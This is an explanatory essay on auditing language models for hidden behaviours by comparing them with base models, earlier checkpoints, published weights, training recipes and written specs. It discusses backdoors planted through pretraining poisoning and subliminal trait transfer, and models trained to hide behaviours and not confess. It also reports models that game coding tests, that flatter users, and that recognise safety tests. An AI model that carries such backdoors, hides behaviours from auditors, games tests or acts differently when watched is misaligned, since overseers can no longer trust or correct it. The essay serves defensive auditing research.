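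Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. They detected real side effects of the training, shorter and poorer answers, but not the assumption itself. Kempf and colleagues found that few of the prompts gave the model a chance to show the assumption, and that it rarely did so even on those.

Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes a more active approach, in which an AI agent writes its own prompts, sends them to both models and follows up on whatever looks different. The agent missed the gender assumption too, although a simple question, such as what to wear to a wedding, can reveal it. Google DeepMind attributes this to the model organism, whose other differences from the base model were more conspicuous. That criticism is fair, but real fine-tuning also changes many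 things at once, so an auditor looking for one hidden behaviour would have the same problem.

Comparing answers reveals unannounced changes in commercial models. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version from September 2025. The share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Google DeepMind's agent found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helpline numbers when it refused to help with weapons, whereas Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm.

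### Do auditors do better with a base model?

Google DeepMind tested this by making small changes to a model's answers whenever the prompt met some condition, such as mentioning an animal. The changes made answers about 10% longer, switched the indentation of Python code between two spaces and four, or reversed the model's habits in typesetting mathematics. One agent could question both the altered model and the original, while another could question only the altered model. The agent with both almost always scored higher.

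In one case, the agent with both models correctly reported the change in indentation but missed that it depended on animals. The agent with only the altered model reported that the model names nearly every dog and cat in its stories "Barnaby". That may well have been true, but the agent couldn't tell whether the habit was new without seeing the original. Both indentation styles are normal, so neither looks odd on its own. This was close to an ideal test for a reference, since the two models differed only in the rewritten answers. When given two identical models, the agent seldom reported a difference.

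*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of auditing tools so far, and it uses more realistic models. Its 56 models are based on Llama 3.3 70B, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it, and all had further training not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with one of 13 sets of tools and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

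With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a helper model write many openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. But none of the tools gave the agent access to the base model, so these results do not show whether a reference helps. Sheshadri and colleagues did compare three of their models with the base model, but only to look for accidental side effects. They found some, including invented facts and off-topic answers.

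They also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to competitive programming, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Agents could easily fail to make good use of Diff Mining's token lists in the same way.

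*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* supplies the missing test, with two methods that it tries on the same 56 models. The first works on weights. It takes the matrix of differences between the fine-tuned and base weights, D, and splits it into simple parts in order of size:

D = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pair of number lists, u and v, defines one pattern of change, and s is that pattern's strength. The method keeps only the first and strongest pattern, on the theory that fine-tuning concentrates the hidden behaviour there. It did substantially better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline on models trained on conversations.

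The second method, adversarial decoding, amplifies logit differences much as Goodfire did, and performed about as well. It also worked when the reference was a model prompted to behave safely instead of the base model. Part of the benefit may therefore come from having any sensible reference to compare against, which would help auditors who can't get the base model or don't trust it.

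## What does diffing miss when the base model or earlier checkpoint is not clean?

Most research on model diffing takes a clean base model for granted. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* states the assumption that fine-tuning put the backdoor into "an originally benign base model". Its best method subtracts one model's weights from the other's and translates the difference into tokens. In 11 of 12 settings, the top ten tokens included one that named the backdoor's behaviour. This result does not apply to a backdoor already in the base model, because subtraction removes whatever the two models share.

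### How a shared behaviour cancels out

In this invented example, someone slipped documents praising Acme printers into a base model's pretraining data. Later, someone else fine-tuned the model to favour a rival brand, Corvo. The table shows the logits for the next word after "The most reliable printers are made by". The auditor has the base and fine-tuned models, but not the clean one.

| Token | Clean model | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned − base |
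|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Brill | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| Corvo | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Delta | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

If no other words are likely, the fine-tuned model recommends Acme 75% of the time and Corvo 23% of the time. Yet a ranking by logit difference, such as *Diff Mining* produces, would put Corvo far ahead, and Acme's 0.1 would look like noise. If the clean logit is c, the poisoned pretraining data adds p and fine-tuning adds q, then

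(c + p + q) − (c + p) = q

The size of p makes no difference. Amplifying the logit difference makes the inherited bias harder to see. With α = 1, the amplified model would recommend Corvo 84% of the time and Acme only 15%, so an auditor reading its answers would see less of the bias than an ordinary user does.

An inherited behaviour shows up in a diff if fine-tuning changes it, so one that fades is easier to find than one that survives intact. Suppose later safety training had lowered Acme's logit from 6 to 4. The difference would be −2, but Diff Mining counts the largest increases, so the auditor would have to rank the decreases as well.

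Anyone who asked this model about printers would notice the bias without a diff. An inherited backdoor would be much harder to find.

### Backdoors from pretraining data

Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether behaviours planted during pretraining survive the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then trained them on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers.

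Three of the four planted behaviours survived to a measurable degree: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating the private text in a prompt after a trigger, and showing a bias towards certain products or false facts without a trigger. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive safety training.

The gibberish backdoor was the most robust, surviving even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned. At the higher rate, some of the finished assistants produced gibberish for every prompt that contained the trigger, but without the trigger they produced no more of it than clean models did. An auditor who compared such an assistant with its own base model would be comparing two models that both contain the backdoor.

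Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker doesn't need to poison a fixed share of the training data. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more data for the larger ones. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. At the 0.1% rate of the earlier experiments, the attacker would have needed about 600 times as much poisoned text.

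This makes it harder to assume that a large base model is clean. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on that point "inconclusive". When they planted a different backdoor in a partly trained model and then continued pretraining on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened. They also studied simple behaviours, and more complex ones might require more documents. There is therefore strong evidence that attackers can plant backdoors during pretraining, but much weaker evidence that those backdoors would survive in a leading commercial assistant.

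### Flaws that nobody planted

A base model can also have flaws that no attacker planted. Reese and colleagues report "natural Trojans", which arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers the shortcut may be able to exploit it like a planted trigger. If the shortcut comes from pretraining and fine-tuning doesn't change it, it cancels out in the diff, just as the printer bias does.

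Pretraining text can affect a model's general disposition too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four versions of a model, each pretrained on data that discussed AI differently. All four then received identical post-training, including 150,000 safety examples. The models pretrained on more positive material about AI remained better aligned than the baselines. Comparing each assistant with its own base would mostly show the effects of the shared post-training, but the important difference already existed between the base models.

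*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether bad fine-tuning adds a new disposition or strengthens one that the base model already has. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, for instance, suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

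The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on pretraining data. They measured how much each feature's average activation rose after fine-tuning, then steered the original model with the 1,000 features whose activation rose most. They found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They called the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining documents, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

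Steering the original GPT-4o with this feature produced misaligned answers, although that model had never trained on the bad advice. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many personas during pretraining, and that bad fine-tuning amplifies the ones that make bad advice more likely. Their reinforcement learning results support this explanation, because reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers also became broadly misaligned, even though the only feedback was a score for each answer. A score contains little information about how to be malicious in general, so the disposition was probably present before this training.

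The method is biased towards that conclusion, because the autoencoder can represent a change only as more or less of the features it has already learned. If fine-tuning had created a new feature, the autoencoder would not have represented it properly. The steering result is better evidence, since it shows that the direction already had this effect in the original model.

The invented numbers below show how three kinds of disposition would look in a diff.

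| Disposition | Strength in base model | Strength in fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Strengthened | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Inherited unchanged | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The last two fine-tuned models are equally bad, but only one shows a difference. The first two have the same difference, so the auditor also has to check how strong the disposition was in the base model. A crosscoder would not necessarily help, because the usual rule treats a feature as exclusive to one model if its direction is at least five times as long in that model as in the other. A disposition that fine-tuning had strengthened sixfold could therefore be listed as a new feature.

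Diffing worked well for emergent misalignment because fine-tuning changed the relevant features. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test detected a problem only when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. But Wang and colleagues describe their case as fairly easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour and could easily reproduce it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow.

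Wang and colleagues also found a reference that was not clean. OpenAI kept a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, without the usual safety training, for internal tests. Before any training on bad advice, it already scored 7% for misalignment, partly because it sometimes recommended suicide to vulnerable users, which the researchers had not known. Fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made this worse. A diff across that fine-tuning would show the flaw growing and make the harmless text look like the cause, but Wang and colleagues think the flaw came from the earlier helpful-only training. To discover this by diffing, an auditor would need a checkpoint from at least one stage earlier.

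Researchers can also use cancellation deliberately. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) arranges its comparison so that changes caused only by the subject of the training data cancel out, leaving those specific to the misaligned examples. This works because the researchers know what the two sides share, whereas an auditor working with an unknown base model does not know what has cancelled.

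### Traits that pass between related models

Fine-tuning data that looks harmless can still pass on a flaw. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a student model on number sequences written by a teacher model. The student picked up the teacher's preferences, although the data contained only numbers. The cat-loving model organism in the activation experiments came from this kind of training.

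The fuller account, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), reports that students of a teacher model that favoured owls named the owl as their favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Training on insecure code had made another teacher misaligned. Its students gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the controls, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the students' training data.

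In these experiments, traits passed only between models with the same or closely matched base models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because they started from the same checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. In outline, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting point by a small change u. This changes the teacher's outputs on the number sequences by about Ju, where J is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first training step is in the direction JᵀJu. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's own change, multiply the two together:

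u · JᵀJu = ‖Ju‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. That length is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs used for training. The student therefore tends to acquire the teacher's other traits, even though the numbers it trains on are unrelated to those traits. The calculation uses the same J for both models, so a common starting point matters.

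If the student's base model is clean, a diff can still reveal the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies such traits from the student's weight changes, without access to its training data. But a diff may miss the trait if the reference has it too. Cloud and colleagues warn that a model that is misaligned at some point in development could pass the misalignment on to later versions through the data it generates. An auditor who compares each version with the one before would then be comparing two models with much the same flaw.

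In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of models. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls and started a lineage from each. Every later generation was a fresh copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on numbers from the previous generation. Across the three lineages, the first models mentioned owls in every test answer, the next generation in 55.6% and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

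From the first generation of students to the tenth, the rate fell by less than four percentage points per generation on average. A comparison of neighbours would therefore show a slight decline in owl answers, while a comparison with the original model would show the preference itself. (Vo and colleagues chose two of the three lineages because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers, so a typical trait might fade sooner.)

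The original model was also useful when the behaviour disappeared. When Vo and colleagues removed the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls. But on every test prompt, their activations were still shifted from the original model's in the owl direction. The researchers had worked out that direction from the first models in the other lineages, but an auditor would not usually know which trait to look for.

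Researchers disagree about how widely subliminal learning occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to them. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it usually vanished when they tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

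*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) did find subliminal learning when all the weights of Pythia-160M, a small open model, were trained. It also found that a common origin isn't strictly necessary. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, the student's preference exceeded that of every control in 97% of runs. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, this happened in 19% of runs, and the median gain in those runs was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 35. When students learned from the teacher's full set of token probabilities, models with the same origin had no consistent advantage.

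The effect is real in several settings but fragile in some of them, and most of the evidence concerns small models and animal preferences. It is safest for auditors to be more suspicious of a reference from the same family if either model trained on the other's outputs or both trained on a common teacher's outputs. Using a reference with a different origin reduces the risk but does not remove it.

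### Chains of checkpoints

A developer who doubts the base model can compare it with checkpoints from earlier in pretraining. These lead back to the random starting weights, which no training data has affected. If θ₀ stands for those weights and θₙ for the final ones, then

θₙ − θ₀ = (θ₁ − θ₀) + (θ₂ − θ₁) + … + (θₙ − θₙ₋₁)

Unless someone tampered with them, the random weights are the cleanest reference available. But the difference from them is everything the model has learned, so the comparison doesn't narrow the search. The steps on the right are smaller and easier to study, but the developer has to inspect every one for a full account. A flaw that entered during a skipped step will be present on both sides of every later comparison.

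Inspecting every step may still miss a flaw that grows slowly. Suppose a bad token's logit rises by 0.08 from each checkpoint to the next. Ordinary training also moves the logit randomly up or down, typically by 0.2 per step, so the developer investigates only changes larger than 0.6, three times that amount. Over k steps, the drift adds up to 0.08k, while the random movements partly cancel and typically reach 0.2√k.

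| Checkpoints compared | Drift | Typical random change | Alarm threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step apart | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.6 | No alarm |
| 25 steps apart | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | No alarm |
| 100 steps apart | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | Alarm |

All 100 comparisons between neighbours would probably pass, even though the token's odds have risen about 3,000-fold. A token that started with a probability of one in 100,000 would now be at about 3%. Jin and Sullivan had an easier task when they compared a chip with its own earlier readings, because their Trojan switched on all at once.

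Comparing distant checkpoints reveals the drift in this example only because the benign changes are random. In real training, useful changes also accumulate in consistent directions, so a longer interval between checkpoints gives the developer more of them to sort through.

Poisoned data could be spread just as thinly. Souly and colleagues scattered their poisoned documents at random through training. If a developer had saved 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, 250 documents would average two or three per interval. The backdoor might still appear fairly suddenly, but no interval would contain an unusual amount of poisoned data.

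Researchers have begun to follow features through pretraining, mainly to understand how models learn language. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on checkpoints of three open models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. To find out when a feature mattered, they estimated how much worse each checkpoint would do on a grammar test with that feature switched off. They then divided each checkpoint's effect by the sum over all the checkpoints compared:

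share for checkpoint c = |effect at c| ÷ sum of |effects| at all checkpoints

In Pythia, several features that mattered early responded to word endings such as "-ists". A feature for plural nouns that describe people mattered mainly at a later checkpoint, and a feature for prepositions mattered only at the last one. The models gradually moved from particular word forms to more abstract concepts.

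One Pythia feature, which responded to "man", had a share of 0.52 after 1 billion training tokens, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. Someone who compared only the last two checkpoints could easily think the model had first learned to use it between them. The choice of reference checkpoint can therefore change a feature's apparent history even when neither checkpoint is faulty.

The study also shows how much a few checkpoints leave out. Bayazit and colleagues chose four per model, at points where grammar scores or activations changed sharply. For OLMo, the last two came after 33 billion and 3 trillion tokens, so about 99% of training fell between them. Grammar scores had mostly levelled off by then, but the activations kept changing. These checkpoints suit a study of grammar, but a safety audit would need many more from that interval.

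It would also need features that remain comparable throughout training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on the last snapshot of Pythia-160M failed on early ones. Training a separate autoencoder for each of 32 snapshots fixed this, but the features no longer matched from one snapshot to the next. A single dictionary for all the snapshots worked better but needed many more parameters. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) also follows features through Pythia's training and finds an early "scaffold" that the model seems to rely on later, though the evidence is only correlational.

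At least one AI company, Anthropic, has compared training snapshots of a commercial model. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a 2025 safety report, describes how the model's internal representations changed during training, using activation diffing and logit diff amplification. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* says the purpose was to track how the model came to recognise that it was being tested. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports Anthropic's conclusion that this recognition "grew more salient during training". When researchers suppressed the relevant features, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

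Comparing snapshots was useful here because it showed Anthropic that its own training had strengthened a tendency that could make safety tests less reliable. But an increase between two snapshots does not show how strong the tendency already was in the first, and the comparison would not have detected a tendency that was equally strong in both.

### What a flawed reference is still good for

An auditor can detect a flaw by comparison even when the base model is not clean, as long as the base has noticeably more or less of that flaw than the suspect. The toxic persona feature existed before the bad fine-tuning, and diffing still found it. Wang and colleagues also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without their misalignment test. The toxic persona feature and three related sarcasm features were among the top 100 out of 2.1 million, a short enough list for a person to read.

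Comparing two releases can catch a bad update even when the older release has many faults of its own. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* suggests that diffing could have flagged the excessively flattering version of GPT-4o before OpenAI released it in April 2025. Nobody tested this at the time, but it is plausible, since the previous version only had to be less flattering for the change to show up.

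A difference from the base may still be harmless. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* compares each backdoored model with a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One weight-based method often ranked the trigger first or second in the backdoored model, but it ranked the trigger just as highly in the control. The method had found a phrase that the model learned to recognise during fine-tuning. The auditor still has to put that phrase in a prompt to check whether it makes the model misbehave.

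Earlier checkpoints become much more useful once someone has found a bad behaviour and can test for it. With 1,000 checkpoints, the developer can test the middle one, keep the half in which the behaviour first appears, and repeat. About ten tests narrow the behaviour's origin to the interval between two neighbouring checkpoints, whose training data the developer can then examine. This assumes that the behaviour stays once it has appeared, which the history of the "man" feature suggests is not always true. If even the oldest saved checkpoint has the behaviour, the developer knows only that it arose before that checkpoint was saved.

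## Does a neural network have anything like a chip's design file?

A chip's design file specifies what the chip is supposed to be, and nobody draws up anything like it for a neural network. The design house chose each cell in the chip for a purpose, so a chip with a different cell in its place is wrong, whatever the reason. Developers of a neural network choose the architecture and the training data, but an automatic procedure sets the billions of weights, and no person decides what any one of them is for. A base model or an earlier checkpoint records only what the model was like at some point in training.

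An inspector might still compare a model against another reference: the weights file that the developer published, the training recipe, or a written statement of how the model should behave.

### The published weights

Unaltered copies of a weights file are identical, and an inspector can easily check this with a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same one. If a downloaded model has the same hash as the developer's copy, the inspector can safely treat the two files as identical.

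No comparison of chips gives that certainty, because process variation forces the inspector to allow for some difference. With files the allowance is zero.

The hash has to come from the developer, because someone who can replace a file on a download site can probably replace the hash printed next to it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for checking this. The developer lists the hash of every file in the release and signs the list with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Google (2025), which helped build the signing software, recommends checking the signature at every handover: when a model reaches a download hub, when a company builds it into a product, and when it becomes the starting point for more training.

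But Google guarantees the result only if the training infrastructure is trustworthy. If poisoned documents had planted a backdoor during pretraining, the developer would sign the backdoored file and every later check would succeed. A mismatch is also hard to interpret. Storing the weights at lower precision changes the hash, just as inserting a backdoor does, and comparing the two hashes doesn't show how much the files differ. The weights file is more like a golden chip than a design file, because it is a finished product and the hash only proves that another copy matches it.

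### Is the provider running the model it names?

Most people use a model through a provider's interface and never see its files. The provider could save money by serving a smaller model, or by quantising the weights, which means storing them with fewer bits. Users would have to detect either change from the answers alone, and these vary between requests because the provider normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

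Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a statistical problem with two samples. The null hypothesis is that the provider's answers come from the same distribution as those of a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends the same prompts to both and compares answers in pairs, counting the positions where two answers have the same character. The test statistic is

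D = average match within the trusted answers + average match within the provider's answers − 2 × average match between the two sets

In an invented example, a prompt has one-word answers, and a match counts as 1 and a mismatch as 0. The trusted copy replies "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%, while the provider's model replies with each half the time. The average match is 0.58 between two replies from the trusted copy, 0.50 between two from the provider's model and 0.50 between one from each, so D is 0.08. If both models answered in the same proportions, D would be zero apart from sampling error. To judge whether a measured D is too large to be chance, the auditor can pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and compare the measured D with the D from each split.

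With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues used it to audit 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models, at under a dollar per audit. Eleven services gave answers that differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had published. At the 1% false alarm rate they used, fewer than one false alarm would be expected among the 31 services.

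A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, used the same test and found that one reseller's "GPT-5" answered differently from the official model. It warns that a pass does not certify a provider, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor sampled.

### Numerical noise

Two honest providers running identical weights can still produce different text because of rounding. This noise is the closest thing a served model has to process variation in chips. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and so does adding another 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. The order depends on the type of chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues,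 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt through one model 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and got 80 different outputs.

Unlike process variation, this noise can be removed on fixed hardware by forcing the same order of additions every time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports that the first software to do this cut throughput by about 61.5%, and that another team later reduced the loss to about 34%. Several widely used serving systems now offer such a mode, according to *Vosti* (2026). But providers use different chips and software, so an auditor comparing providers still needs a test that tolerates noise.

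Karvonen and colleagues reduce the randomness by having the provider and the auditor share a random seed. Many systems choose a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total. With the seed, the auditor can generate the same random numbers and work out which token the provider should have chosen. The score for each token is the gap between the highest total and the total of the token that the provider returned. In this invented example the auditor expects "tea":

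| Token | Logit | Random number | Total | Score if the provider returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
| coffee | 4.20 | 1.06 | 5.26 | 0.04 |
| milk | 3.00 | 0.90 | 3.90 | 1.40 |

Rounding could easily explain "coffee", but not "milk". The null hypothesis is that the provider followed the agreed settings and any difference comes only from numerical noise. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest systems.

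More than 98% of tokens match exactly when the provider is honest, so 300 tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999. Smaller changes were harder to detect, for the same reason that small Trojans are. For one model, when the honest systems included different types of chip, the test detected a 10% increase in temperature (a setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is) with an AUC of only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens. On matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the increase.

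In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B. They requested the most likely token each time, which makes a shared seed unnecessary. Two providers' outputs were consistent with the advertised model. The other three diverged more, but two of those used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the gap. A dishonest provider could pass this test by serving the real model only for requests with this unusual setting.

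Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, itself supplies the reference. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that Moonshot's tool sends a fixed set of prompts to a provider and compares the resulting tool calls (requests to run outside software) with those of the official service. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors' tool-calling statistics were only 61–72% similar to the reference. These differences can have innocent causes, such as faulty chat templates. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, which describes debugging Kimi K2 on a popular open-source serving system, recommends copies of the model with corrected templates. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which announces a broader set of checks, traces many of the anomalies that users reported to wrong sampling settings.

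### Substituting only some of the answers

A careful cheat would send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the named model would have been unlikely to write. For each answer it calculates

z = (surprise of the tokens − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

where the surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability under the named model. A provider's legitimate settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores centre on zero. The auditor then counts the answers with z above 3 and compares the count with the worst case among 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

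The false alarm rate stayed below 7% at all 26 honest services tested. When a cheaper model answered about 10% of 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of catching the substitution in 13 of 16 settings. Under the same calibration, adapted versions of two older tests, including the one from Gao and colleagues, had no chance of catching it. But *API-TAIL* also failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform, and a recent predecessor is an obvious choice for a provider who wants to cheat unnoticed.

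These tests need a copy of the weights, or at least a trusted copy of the model to sample from. For closed models, *KBF* (2026) uses the developer's official service as the reference and tests with questions at the edge of the model's knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions in its experiments and raised no false alarms on 16 honest controls. With so few controls, however, having no false alarms would be fairly unsurprising even if the true false alarm rate were 10%.

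### Rerunning the recipe

Checking a model's weights or answers shows which model someone is using, but not how the developer made it. To check how it was made, an inspector could use the training recipe, which leads to the weights somewhat as a design file leads to a chip. Open-source software has a well-tested version of this idea called reproducible builds. Anyone can compile the published source code and check that the result matches the distributed program bit for bit, which exposes a tampered build server. Hatta argues that AI needs the same practice, because publishing the weights, code and data does not let outsiders confirm that the code and data produced those weights.

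Rerunning a published training recipe usually gives a different weights file. *TabOmics* (2026), a small model, is a typical case. It was released with its settings and random seeds, but its developers had not set their GPUs (the chips that did the training) to repeat calculations exactly, and they had run some stages before fixing a seed that affected the training data. Even using the same software, seed and settings may not be enough. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) did this on three types of GPU and still got different models. Tiny rounding differences grow because each training step starts from the weights produced by the previous step.

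This matters because the inspector then needs a tolerance, as with chips. In a proof-of-learning scheme, which Jia and colleagues introduced in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the trainer keeps a log of the data and of intermediate checkpoints. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the logged checkpoint, and accepts an interval if

‖recomputed weights − logged weights‖ ≤ δ

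where δ allows for hardware noise. Each check starts afresh from the trainer's own log, so small departures can add up. With 1,000 intervals, a dishonest trainer could in principle end up as far as 1,000 × δ from where honest steps would have led, without failing a single check.

Fang and colleagues built attacks that they say always produce a fake log the verifier will accept. They argue in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that proving any such scheme secure would require solving open problems in learning theory. Choi and colleagues later suggested a protocol that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, and tests whether the model has memorised the data it was supposedly trained on. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that Choi and colleagues tested the protocol only against single attacks, not combinations.

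Exact replay removes the need for a tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues trained at high precision, rounded the intermediate results, and had the trainer record which way to round in close cases. This made training identical on all three GPUs for models of up to 117 million parameters. If an auditor's hashes don't match the trainer's, a binary search finds the first step that differs.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went much further in *OPEN-1B*. They fixed the order of every sum, every batch of data and every exchange between machines, then trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and check that every bit matches. Training ran about five times slower than with standard software.

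Replaying a few steps is not enough to verify the whole run. At the model's main batch size, 400 billion tokens is about 85,000 steps, so an auditor who replays 100 random steps has about a 0.1% chance of picking a particular bad step. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor could fit into one step, although a backdoor learned that quickly might not last. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to cover the run between them.

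Fine-tuning is shorter and easier to audit. In Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, the provider commits to its records before learning which steps the auditor will replay. Their tests reproduced 2,100 steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. If one step in a 200-step run is dishonest, replaying ten random steps has a 5% chance of selecting it, and ten dishonest steps raise that to 41%. Looking first at steps with unusual statistics cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates. It cost 38% more when the cheating consisted of skipped updates, which did not look unusual. (These comparisons set the number of checks using knowledge of where the cheating was, which a real auditor would not have.)

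A successful replay proves that the developer followed the declared recipe, but that recipe may itself include poisoned data. Xia and colleagues do not cover harmful data that the parties openly agreed to use, and Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove biases. Publishing the data lets people search it, but 250 poisoned documents are hard to find among 400 billion tokens. The recipe also does not specify the purpose of any weight. For the largest models, Hatta considers full reproduction unrealistic at 2026 prices and suggests rebuilding only parts of a run.

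### A written statement of conduct

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. Like a design, they state what the product is for, and an inspector can use them to find fault with a model without comparing it to a second one. The inherited bias towards Acme printers, which cancelled out in the diff, would still break a rule requiring impartial advice.

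A written statement also helps the inspector interpret a diff. A diff of the overly flattering GPT-4o might have shown that flattery had increased. The Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy, which was a reason to call the increase a fault.

Software can compare a chip with its design file one position at a time, but it can't compare a network's weights with written rules that way. The instruction not to flatter users has no position in the network. Two quite different networks could also both follow it, so it doesn't specify one correct set of weights. The usual way to turn the written rules into weights is to train a model, and the result of that training is what the inspector wants to check.

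Chip designers also start from a description of what the circuit should do, but theirs can be exact. The standard for AES encryption defines the correct output for every key and input, and engineers can use software to check a circuit against it. By contrast, two careful graders may disagree about whether a model's reply is flattering or merely polite.

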